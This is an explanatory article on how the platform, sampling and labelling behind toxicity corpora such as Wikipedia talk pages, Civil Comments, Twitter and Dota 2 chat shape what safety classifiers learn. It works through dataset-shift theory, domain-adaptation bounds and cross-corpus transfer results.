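# How the source platform of a toxicity corpus shapes what safety classifiers learn

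## How a toxicity corpus is made and where the main ones come from

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a text harmful. That can depend on where the text appears. "That was ez" ("easy") is praise under a recipe, but players of Dota 2, an online team combat game, type "ez" in chat to taunt their opponents. *CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) generally counts it as an insult. Conversely, "kill the fucking helicopter" is harmless in a Dota 2 match but would look alarming under a news article.

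Websites use safety classifiers to hide comments or pass them to a moderator. Chatbot companies use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers, and social scientists use them to measure how hostile online talk has become. Nearly all of these classifiers learn from examples. Somebody collects texts, asks people to label each one as harmful or not, and fits a model to the labels. The labeled collection is called a toxicity corpus, and the site, game or service its texts come from is its source platform.

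Most toxicity corpora come from a handful of platforms. How far does the choice of platform determine what a classifier flags and misses? When a classifier fails in a new setting, how much of the failure comes from the source platform, and how much from the way the corpus's builders picked and labelled the posts?

### From platform to classifier

Developers of toxicity classifiers choose a source, pick posts from it, write a definition of harm, collect labels, train a model, and set the score above which the model flags a text. The platform affects the first four steps directly and the last two indirectly.

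Researchers choose a source largely by what data they can get. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) were able to build one of the first large public corpora because Wikipedia publishes its full editing history. They extracted 63 million comments, written between 2004 and 2015, from the talk pages where editors argue about articles and each other. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) cite an earlier observation that platforms typically don't share moderated posts, for reasons of privacy, ethics and public relations. A corpus collected from a live site therefore contains the abuse that moderators missed or allowed, but little of what they removed. For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) collected Reddit comments using a published list of toxic forums,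 and had to skip three that no longer existed.

A corpus can keep losing posts after release because platform rules often let researchers share only post IDs. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* that hateful posts are especially likely to vanish before another team downloads them. Wikipedia is a partial exception, since an attack that another editor deletes normally stays in the page's history.

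Harmful posts are rare, which makes it difficult to choose posts for a corpus. Wulczyn and his co-authors first labelled 37,611 random comments and found personal attacks in 0.9% of them, or roughly 340, which is too few to train on. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block, and 16.9% of those were attacks. On these figures, blocked users wrote at least 97% of the attacks in the corpus. A classifier trained on it therefore largely learns how people write around the time Wikipedia blocks them for personal attacks.

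Other teams collect examples by searching for keywords. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) began with Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used one of the terms, downloaded those users' timelines, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. Only 5% of these tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of their labellers. Qian and colleagues also searched by keyword, on Reddit and on Gab, a social network that many people moved to after Twitter blocked them, but they kept the whole conversation around each hit. A keyword list limits the vocabulary of the harmful examples, though keeping the whole conversation loosens that limit somewhat.

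In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) drew 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random from Twitter's live feed and chose the other 12.5% for strongly negative sentiment plus at least one offensive word. They report that about 4% of the random sample was abusive or hateful, but that rate could not produce the 18.5% of judgments that were abusive or hateful across the whole corpus, even if all the other tweets were harmful. The 4% looks like a share of a pooled comparison set in which only half the tweets were random, which would put the rate among random tweets nearer 8%.

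Then somebody has to write down what counts as harmful.

- Toxicity is the broadest term. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, who worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, apply it to any comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would drive someone out of a conversation. Usage varies: Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, call a text toxic if it contains vulgar or profane language, whether or not it attacks anyone.
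- Hate speech is an attack on a group, or on a person as a member of it, because of race, religion, sexual orientation or the like. de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, required a deliberate attack, on a specific group, motivated by that group's identity. "You suck" is toxic but is not hate speech. A calm statement that people of some faith have no right to live in a country is hate speech without a rude word in it.
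- Unsafe content is the chatbot developers' term. Besides abuse it usually takes in requests and answers that could help someone do harm, so a courteous question about building a bomb is unsafe and neither toxic nor hateful.

These definitions reflect platforms' own rules. The Wikipedia raters were asked whether a comment contained "a personal attack or harassment", which follows Wikipedia's policy against personal attacks. Qian and colleagues gave their raters Facebook's definition of hate speech and had them apply it to Reddit and Gab. Definitions can also differ between two corpora from the same platform, which affects a classifier trained on one and used on the other. Raters for Davidson's Twitter corpus tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, while an earlier Twitter corpus by Waseem and Hovy (2016) has a separate category for sexism,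 which covers 20% of its tweets.

The people who apply the definition may not know the platform. Weld and colleagues ran a trial with four gamers and two non-gamers. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.755 for all six and 0.785 for the gamers alone. They attributed this small gap to the non-gamers' poor grasp of the slang and let only gamers label the full corpus. Founta and colleagues hired crowd workers to judge English-language tweets, and 48% of them came from Venezuela, compared with 9.8% from the United States.

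Labels can also depend on how much of the conversation raters see. Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the raters who labelled its comments saw each one without the comment it replied to. De Gibert and colleagues let raters who were labelling sentences from Stormfront, the largest white nationalist forum, call up earlier posts. The raters did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the rest, usually because they did not know a slang word or could not tell whom an offensive remark was about.

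Training turns the labels into a scoring rule. The model gives each text a score ŷ between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

where y is the label. Wulczyn and his co-authors tried setting y to 0 or 1 by majority vote and also to the share of raters who saw an attack (0.7 if seven of ten did). The shares gave better classifiers. Their inputs were only words or short runs of characters, so everything the model knew about Wikipedia came from how often each run appeared in attacks and in other comments.

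The harmless posts therefore matter as much as the harmful ones. De Gibert and colleagues scored every word w on Stormfront by a difference of two association measures that simplifies to

log [p(w | hate) / p(w | no hate)].

They then did the same for two-word phrases. "White power" was among the phrases most typical of sentences without hate speech, because it is part of everyday talk on the forum. A classifier that learned from those frequencies alone would treat the phrase as weak evidence that a sentence is not hate speech.

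The last step is to set the threshold. Wulczyn and his co-authors balanced missed attacks against false alarms so that their estimate of the total number of attacks on Wikipedia would be about right. That balance depends on Wikipedia's mix of comments. A default threshold can flag far too many comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had the open language model Qwen2.5-7B judge news comments from Civil Comments and flagged those with a toxicity probability above one half. This flagged 57.0% of the comments, while human raters called 7.6% toxic.

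### The main corpora

The chatbot row below is based on Yue and Vance's description of the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue corpus, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The other figures come from the papers that introduced the corpora, except the dates for Civil Comments, which come from TensorFlow's catalogue.

| Platform | Described by | Period | Size | How the builders picked posts | What raters labelled | Share harmful |
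|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | Wulczyn and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 115,737 comments | One third random, two thirds around user blocks | Personal attacks | 11.7% (0.9% of the random part) |
| News sites (Civil Comments) | Borkan and colleagues | 2015–2017 | 1,804,875 comments | Public archive of the closed service | Toxicity | 8.0% |
| Twitter | Founta and colleagues | 30 March–9 April 2017 | 80,000 tweets | 87.5% random, 12.5% likely abusive | Abusive, hateful, spam or normal | 11% of judgments abusive, 7.5% hateful |
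| Twitter | Davidson and colleagues | Not stated | 24,802 tweets | Hatebase terms | Hate speech, offensive or neither | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
| Reddit | Qian and colleagues | Not stated | 22,324 comments | Keywords in ten forums, with the surrounding conversation | Hate speech | 23.5% |
| Gab | Qian and colleagues | October 2018 | 33,776 posts | Keywords, with the surrounding conversation | Hate speech | 43.3% |
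| Stormfront | de Gibert and colleagues | 2002–2017 | 9,916 sentences | Random posts from 22 sub-forums | Hate speech | 11.3% |
| Dota 2 chat | Weld and colleagues | Not stated | 44,869 messages | Chat logs of 1,921 matches | Explicit and implicit toxicity | 19.7% |
| Chatbot dialogues | Yue and Vance | Not stated | 78,874 turns | Adversarial conversations | Unsafe turns | 39.2% |

The percentages in the last column depend partly on how each corpus was sampled, so they don't show that Reddit, at 23.5%, is twice as hateful as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, at 11.3%. The Reddit comments were collected around keyword matches in ten forums with a bad reputation, while the Stormfront sentences come from random posts. Comparing Gab with Reddit is somewhat fairer because the same team used the same keywords and instructions for both, but the team searched only popular threads in chosen forums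 on Reddit and a whole month of posts across Gab.

The comments in Jigsaw's first competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, came from Wikipedia talk pages, but they are often misattributed to Civil Comments. Edman and colleagues make this mistake, although their table gives the same number of test comments, 63,978, as TensorFlow lists for the scored test set of the Wikipedia corpus, alongside 159,571 training comments. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) also gives Wikipedia as the source. Jigsaw had earlier released over 100,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled toxic or healthy, as *Wikipedia Talk Labels*. Civil Comments supplied a later contest, on unintended bias. Training on the first Kaggle corpus and testing on Civil Comments therefore tests transfer between two platforms, but a reader who thinks both came from news sites will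 mistake it for a test within one platform.

Twitter supplies more corpora than any other platform. In 2019 Qian and colleagues listed nine earlier hate speech and harassment corpora, six of which drew on Twitter wholly or partly. Yin and Zubiaga's 2021 review covers 15 corpora that researchers had used to study how well classifiers trained on one corpus work on another, and nine of them include Twitter. So do about half of the 35 English corpora in Edman and colleagues' 2026 collection. The three lists served different purposes, so the apparent decline in Twitter's share may not be real, but Twitter is far ahead in all of them.

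Toxicity research rests on a narrow base of data because researchers keep reusing the same few corpora. Vidgen and Derczynski wrote in 2020 that three dominate the field. Waseem and Hovy's corpus appears in seven of the eight studies that Yin and Zubiaga compare, and Qian and colleagues noted that nine users wrote all 1,972 of its racist tweets. Founta's 80,000 tweets come from eleven days in one spring. A result attributed to Twitter as a whole can therefore reflect only a few users or a short period.

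### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, 50 of them harmful. A classifier flags 60 comments, of which 40 are harmful and 20 are harmless. It misses the other 10 harmful comments.

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful: 40/60, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags: 40/50, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. The harmless class has an F1 of its own, here 0.98, and macro-F1 averages the classes: 0.86.
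- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags: 20/950, or 2.1%.

All of these depend on the threshold, and Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change results drastically. Average precision does not depend on a single threshold, because it is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect ranking of the 1,000 comments scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.05, the share of harmful comments.

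A classifier can have a high average score across classes and still do poorly on the class that matters. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall score was high mainly because the class of merely offensive tweets was large and easier to classify.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of texts that are harmful. If the same classifier is used on a site where 10 comments in 1,000 are harmful, and keeps its recall of 0.80 and its false positive rate of 2.1%, it catches 8 harmful comments and wrongly flags about 21 harmless ones. Precision falls to 0.28 and F1 to 0.41, although the classifier recognises each kind of comment as well as before. Prevalence differs more between random Wikipedia comments (0.9%) and the Wikipedia corpus (11.7%) than it does in this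 example, so part of any fall in F1 from one corpus to another may be due to prevalence rather than language.

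## Why the source platform should matter in theory

A classifier's score is an estimate of a probability, and that probability belongs to the corpus the classifier learned from. Suppose the corpus contains many copies of one message, and raters called a share q of them harmful. The training loss, averaged over those copies, is lowest when the score ŷ equals q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for a text x therefore approaches

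P(y = 1 | x; platform, sampling rule, definition).

The classifier's score estimates the probability that a post x is harmful (y = 1) among posts selected from one platform by one rule and labelled under one definition. Training does nothing to make the score accurate for posts from other platforms, or for posts selected or labelled differently. The usual test doesn't reveal this because it uses a held-back part of the same corpus. Yin and Zubiaga point out that such a test assumes future posts will come from the same distribution.

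Bayes' theorem shows what goes into the score:

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)].

Here π is the prevalence. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the text appears among harmful posts and among harmless ones. Both factors can differ between platforms.

### Three differences between platforms

Researchers had long used conflicting names for such changes when *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard definitions. Here, S denotes the source platform and T the target platform.

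- Covariate shift means that the texts differ: P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), while P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x). Dota 2 players write about helicopters and news commenters write about elections, but both groups would give any particular message the same label.
- Prior probability shift means that the prevalence differs: P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y), while P_S(x | y) = P_T(x | y). Harmful posts read the same on both platforms and are simply more common on one of them.
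- Concept shift means that the same text deserves a different label: P_S(y | x) ≠ P_T(y | x). In the strict definition the texts themselves stay equally common. "That was ez" is an example, and so are the code words that Yin and Zubiaga describe, such as "Skype" and "banana", which some users turn into slurs to get past moderators.

Real platforms rarely differ in only one of these ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that the texts and the labelling rule rarely both change, and considered such cases impossible to solve. For toxicity, these cases seem normal. Dota 2 chat and news comments differ in vocabulary, in how players and readers interpret the same words, and probably in how common toxicity is.

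The prevalence is also not independent of the other two, since

P_T(y = 1) = Σ P_T(x) P_T(y = 1 | x),

where the sum runs over all texts. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, argue that on social media the words usually cause the label: somebody writes a message, and readers then find it toxic or not. If so, prevalence changes because the texts or the readers' standards change, and a pure prior probability shift is an idealisation. It is still a useful one, because its effects are simple arithmetic.

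### One word on two platforms

In an invented example, "kill" appears in 2% of toxic news comments and 0.2% of benign ones. In a shooter game's chat, it appears in 5% of both toxic and benign messages, because killing is part of the game. On both platforms, 10% of posts are toxic.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 news comments are toxic, and the word "kill" appears in 20 of the toxic comments and 18 of the benign ones. A model trained on these comments that uses only this word learns that a comment containing it has a 20/38, or 53%, chance of being toxic. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 game messages are also toxic, but the word appears in 50 toxic messages and 450 benign ones. A game message containing "kill" then has a 50/500, or 10%, chance of being toxic, the same as game messages overall, so the word is no evidence of toxicity there. If the news model flags everything it scores above 50%, it flags all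 500 game messages containing the word and is wrong about 450 of them.

The probability of toxicity given "kill" can differ between platforms without concept shift, that is, without a change in the labelling rule for whole messages. Readers on both platforms might all agree that "I'll kill you, you worthless idiot" is toxic and "kill the helicopter" is not. In that case, only the mix of messages differs, and the conditional probability changes because the model ignores the rest of the sentence. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows more generally that two datasets can share a labelling rule for the full input but not for simpler features derived from it.

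A pure change in prevalence survives the same treatment. Wu and Resnick give the short proof. A classifier's score C depends only on the text, so

P(C | y) = Σ P(C | x) P(x | y),

and if harmful texts have the same distribution on both platforms, so do their scores.

The kind of shift a classifier faces therefore depends partly on how much text it reads. The word and character models that Wulczyn and his co-authors trained on Wikipedia would be exposed to the "kill" problem. A language model that reads the whole message can avoid it if it was trained on enough messages in which killing is harmless. But even that model can't tell whether "that was ez" is toxic if it sees only those three words, because the text is identical in both places.

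### The same classifier at a lower prevalence

The example of the 1,000 comments showed precision falling with prevalence while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. In general, for recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has an r of 0.8 and an f of 0.05. At 10% prevalence, it correctly flags 80 of every 1,000 posts and wrongly flags 45, so its precision is 64%. At 0.7% prevalence, it correctly flags 5.6 and wrongly flags about 50, so its precision is about 10%.

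If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' theorem also gives the correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as a prior probability adjustment. The site multiplies the odds from the old score by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Going from 10% to 0.7% multiplies them by about 0.063, so a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of about 6%. To flag only posts that are more likely toxic than not, the site would have to raise its threshold on the old score from 0.5 to about 0.94, which would lower recall. The adjustment corrects the probabilities but does not change the ranking of the posts.

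It also requires knowing the new prevalence. Wu and Resnick warn against estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on other data unless people label some of the new data. Their study shows how hard it is to separate differences in prevalence from differences in language. They gathered comments on the same news stories from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, and had US crowd workers label about 1,150 from each platform using the Perspective API's definition of toxicity. A comment that Perspective scored at 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms, though the differences were modest.

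Differences in prevalence might explain that gap. Differences in topic, definition or rater pool can't easily explain it, because the study held them roughly constant. Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93% of the comments were toxic on YouTube, against 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. If a score meant a 30% chance of toxicity on Twitter/X, the higher prevalence alone would make it mean about 38% on YouTube. This is only a plausibility check, because the prevalence estimates themselves depend on how the scores map to labels. Still, the same score can mean different things on two platforms even if people write the same way on both.

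### Where sampling comes in

All of these shifts can occur within a single platform. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe sampling with a variable s, which is 1 if a post enters the corpus and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting shift depends on what determines s.

If the builders pick posts at random, s depends on nothing and the corpus matches the platform, apart from random variation. If they pick by keyword, s depends on the text, which can produce covariate shift. A developer can in principle correct this shift by giving each post the weight 1 / P(s = 1 | x), so that a post with a one in ten chance of being picked counts ten times. This doesn't work for posts that had no chance of being picked. Davidson and colleagues kept only tweets that contained a Hatebase term, so weighting cannot recover the hate speech that contained none.

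If s depends only on the label, as when someone adds harmful posts from an already labelled pool to balance the classes, the result is prior probability shift. Choosing posts near user blocks, as Wulczyn et al. did, raises the prevalence of attacks but also changes the kinds of attack and harmless comment in the corpus.

Sampling affects the labelling rule less. If raters see only the text, the way it was sampled does not affect their judgement, unless repeated exposure to abuse changes their standards. Sampling can still change how strongly a word predicts toxicity, as it did with "kill", but the label for a whole message should stay the same. Concept shift has to come from a different definition of toxicity, different raters, or a community in which the words mean something different. Of these, only the community comes from the platform. The corpus's builders choose the definition and the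 raters, so both can differ between two corpora from Twitter.

Using a filter can also cause shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss spammers, who keep rewriting their messages to get past filters. Users who respell slurs do the same to a toxicity filter, so the classifier itself can make the language on the target platform less like the corpus.

### A limit on the error at the target

How bad can the damage be? The best-known answer is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain, in their sense, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them, so a platform with its own posts and standards counts as one. For any classifier h from a given family, such as all linear classifiers over a fixed vocabulary,

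ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

There is one more term when d comes from a sample of posts, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of posts on the source platform that h labels wrongly. ε_T(h) is the same share on the target platform.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of texts. Take two classifiers from the family and measure how often they disagree with each other on source posts and on target posts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce.
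- λ is the lowest total, source error plus target error, that any single classifier in the family can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. If h misclassifies a target post, either h* misclassifies it too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They disagree on a source post only if one of them misclassifies it, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

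Measuring the divergence doesn't require labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source posts from target posts. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the further apart the platforms are. They tried this on Amazon reviews, training on reviews of books, DVDs and other products and testing on reviews of clothing. Training on product types more distant from clothing gave higher errors, as the theory suggests.

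They treated λ as negligible for those reviews, which was reasonable because "waste of money" is a complaint whether the product is a book or a shirt. The same can't be assumed for toxicity. Suppose that remarks like "that was ez" make up the same 5% of messages on a recipe site and in a game, but are friendly on the site and taunts in the game. A classifier that reads only the text must give each remark one label, which will be wrong in one of the two places. So λ is at least 0.05, however large the model or the corpus. If 10% of the game's messages are toxic, these remarks are half of them, and a classifier that labels the recipe site correctly will miss at least half of the game's toxic messages.

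Many popular methods look for features with the same distribution on every platform and train the classifier on those. This shrinks d but does not resolve the disagreement about labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that it can even make things worse.

In their example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1. The inputs are then indistinguishable, so the divergence is 0. But the positive inputs are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target.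 Any classifier is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so λ rises to 1.

The classifier needed information about which domain an input came from, and the original numbers provided it. In game chat, the names of heroes and weapons provide similar information, which helps a model identify the text as match chat and interpret "ez" as a taunt. Methods built on causal graphs, such as the one in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), assume that the core of hate stays constant across platforms while its targets vary. This amounts to assuming that concept shift is small.

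Zhao and colleagues also prove that a difference in prevalence sets a minimum combined error for any classifier whose features have the same distribution on both platforms. For prevalences of 10% and 0.7%, that minimum is about 1.8 percentage points by their formula. This is well below the 5 points from the disputed remarks, though both figures depend on invented numbers.

### What the bound leaves open

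The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't predict failure. In the Amazon experiments, the estimated distance for books and DVDs alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues say that their curves aren't meant as numerical estimates of the true error. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) computed four later bounds for neural networks that classified digits and X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, with one labelling rule for both domains and overlapping inputs, but all four bounds came out above 1, the highest possible error rate. Setting aside part of the training data to tighten the bounds made some of them informative.

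Calculating λ also requires labels from the target platform, and a developer with plenty of those could train on them instead. Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the average difference between the two platforms' labelling rules, which is easier to interpret. But Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this difference has no definite value where the texts don't overlap. For example, the data can't show how readers of a news site would label Dota 2 slang that has never appeared there. Chen and Xia instead match each source input with similar target inputs and compare their labels, which gives a quantity they can estimate from labelled samples of both domains. They tested this method on enzymes and images, so we don't yet know how well it works for slang.

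The bound has two further gaps that matter for toxicity. It limits only the overall error rate, and at 0.7% prevalence a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.7% but a recall of zero. Also, d and λ are the same in both directions, so only the source error can make the bound for training on Wikipedia and testing on Twitter differ from the bound for the reverse.

### What each difference should look like in a test

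The theory is more useful for diagnosis than for forecasting. Each kind of shift should produce a distinct pattern in the results when a classifier trained on one platform is tested on another.

- If only the texts differ, errors should cluster in posts unlike anything in the corpus, and the classifier should do about as well as before on posts that resemble it. Raters from both platforms should agree when they label the same posts. A model that has read more widely should lose less, since a model that had learned the labelling rule perfectly would have nothing to unlearn. Adding labelled posts from the target should help even if the original raters label them.
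- If only the prevalence differs, recall and the false positive rate should stay the same at a fixed threshold, and so should the chance that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one. Precision, F1 and average precision should change. Resampling the test posts to match the corpus's prevalence should make the whole drop disappear.
- If the labels differ, the classifier should make confident mistakes on familiar wording. Raters from the two communities should disagree about identical posts, and more data from the source should not help. Fresh labels under the target's own standards should help, and so should telling the model where a post comes from, once it has labelled examples from both places. If the cause is the definition rather than the community, the same mistakes should appear between two corpora from a single platform.

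## Tests that train on one platform and measure on another

Researchers usually look for these patterns by training a classifier on each of several corpora and testing every classifier on every corpus. They arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each classifier and a column for each set of test texts. The diagonal holds the ordinary results, where the training and test texts come from the same corpus.

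Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained the language model BERT on each of four English Twitter corpora and tested each resulting model on all four. Three of the corpora come from Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. The fourth, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), has 14,100 tweets, a third of them offensive. Swamy and colleagues held back a fifth of each corpus for testing, reduced all labels to abusive or not abusive, and reported macro-F1.

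| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

The OLID classifier scored 0.77 on its own corpus and 0.92 on Founta's. It scored higher on Founta's tweets because they are easier to classify; the classifier trained on them scored 0.93. Comparing scores within a column of the grid keeps the test texts and their labels fixed, and by that comparison the OLID classifier is 2 points worse than the one trained on Founta's corpus. Measured this way, the twelve drops in the grid range from 2 to 41 points and average 18. Yin and Zubiaga give the range as 2 to 30, which doesn't match the original table.

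### Large falls within Twitter

Every tweet in this grid came from Twitter, so a change of platform can't explain any of the falls.

The worst transfer was from Waseem and Hovy's corpus to Davidson's. The classifier trained on the first labelled 56% of tweets in the second correctly, while labelling every tweet abusive would have been correct for 77%. Deleted tweets are part of the reason. When Swamy and colleagues downloaded Waseem and Hovy's corpus, only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still available, compared with 2,910 of its 3,383 sexist ones. The classifier therefore learned to detect sexism, but most of the abusive tweets in Davidson's corpus are offensive in other ways.

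OLID has the opposite gap. Swamy and his co-authors trained a classifier on OLID and tested it on the other corpora in full. It labeled 97% of Founta's abusive tweets offensive, but only 43% of Waseem and Hovy's sexist ones. OLID's tweets are mostly political, and a search of the corpus for sexist terms found only 55 matches.

Two outside classifiers did very well on Founta's corpus, perhaps because its abusive tweets are openly abusive and any classifier that has learned to recognise swearing will find most of them. This seems more likely than the explanation Swamy and his co-authors suggest, which is that the corpus resembles OLID. They base this on the roughly 6,600 hits that OLID's search terms get in it, but their copy of the corpus has almost 100,000 tweets, and the same terms get about 12,200 hits in OLID's 14,100 tweets, so the resemblance isn't close.

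Older neural networks did no better within Twitter. Yin and Zubiaga describe two studies, by Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) and Arango and colleagues (2020), in which such networks lost around 30 macro-F1 points or more when trained on one Twitter corpus and tested on another.

### Falls between platforms are about as large

The first large grid of train-and-test pairs covered several platforms. *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online* (Karan and Šnajder, 2018) used nine English corpora and a linear support vector machine, a simple model that gives each word a weight and adds the weights. Two corpora contain news comments, one from Canada's *Globe and Mail* and the other from Fox News. Two are Twitter corpora, one by Waseem and Hovy and a later one by Waseem alone. Karan and Šnajder list a fifth, TRAC, as Twitter data, while Yin and Zubiaga list it as data from both Facebook and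 Twitter. The other four are from Wikipedia and share some comments, so Karan and Šnajder draw no conclusions from transfer among them.

The table below includes only one Wikipedia corpus, the one from the first Kaggle competition. The scores are F1 on the abusive class alone. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the F1 of a program that flags every text. Such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π of abusive texts, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

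| Trained on | Globe and Mail | Fox News | TRAC | Waseem | Waseem and Hovy | Wikipedia (Kaggle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globe and Mail | **0.82** | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Fox News | 0.36 | **0.49** | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| TRAC | 0.70 | 0.42 | **0.55** | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Waseem | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 | **0.68** | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.42 | **0.74** | 0.19 |
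| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | **0.64** |
| *Flag everything* | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Karan and Šnajder report that F1 often falls by more than half. They rule out the size of the training corpus as the whole explanation, because classifiers trained on large corpora also did badly on small ones.

F1 fell about as much between Twitter corpora as between platforms. The cleanest test uses the two Waseem corpora as targets and leaves out TRAC, whose source is in doubt. F1 fell by an average of 41 points when the training corpus was the other Twitter corpus, and by 43 when it came from a news site or Wikipedia. Counting TRAC as a Twitter corpus, both as a source and as a target, gives average falls of 37 points within Twitter and 36 between platforms. These averages show no sign of a large platform effect, but they rest on only two Twitter pairs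 without TRAC and six with it, so they can't rule out a modest one.

One result in particular counts against the idea that a shared platform helps. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the classifier trained on Waseem's later Twitter corpus scored 0.17, lower than every other classifier in the full grid, including all four trained on Wikipedia. The ten words it weighted most heavily as signs of abuse include "howtospotafeminist" and "blondemoment", which look like hashtags, as well as "models" and "adorable". Such words can separate the classes in a few thousand tweets but be of little use on other data, even from the same site, which may explain the low score.

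Differences in how corpora define toxicity could produce the lowest scores between platforms. The Kaggle classifier's F1 of 0.05 on the *Globe and Mail* corpus means that it found only about 3% of the toxic comments. Karan and Šnajder counted a comment in that corpus as toxic if even one rater thought it mildly so, which made 63% of the comments toxic. A classifier trained on a Wikipedia corpus where 10% of comments are positive would miss many of those comments even if newspaper readers and Wikipedia editors wrote the same way.

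The flag-everything row also casts doubt on a popular reading of these grids, that corpora with a larger share of abuse transfer better. Swamy and colleagues drew this conclusion, citing their own results for Davidson's corpus and Karan and Šnajder's for TRAC and the *Globe and Mail*. The *Globe and Mail* classifier beats flagging everything on only one of the eight other corpora, and there by less than 2 points. Flagging too much can raise a classifier's F1 on the abusive class, and training on a mostly abusive corpus encourages it. This objection applies less to Swamy's own grid, because macro-F1 also counts mistakes on harmless tweets. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, crediting explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

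A classifier can have a low F1 and still have learned something useful. Only nine or ten of the 60 transfer scores outside the Wikipedia group beat flagging everything, but a cautious classifier that is usually right when it flags something can also fall below that baseline. Moving its threshold might recover much of the loss. Karan and Šnajder don't report precision and recall separately, so their grid doesn't show whether a low-scoring classifier ranks posts badly or just has a badly placed threshold.

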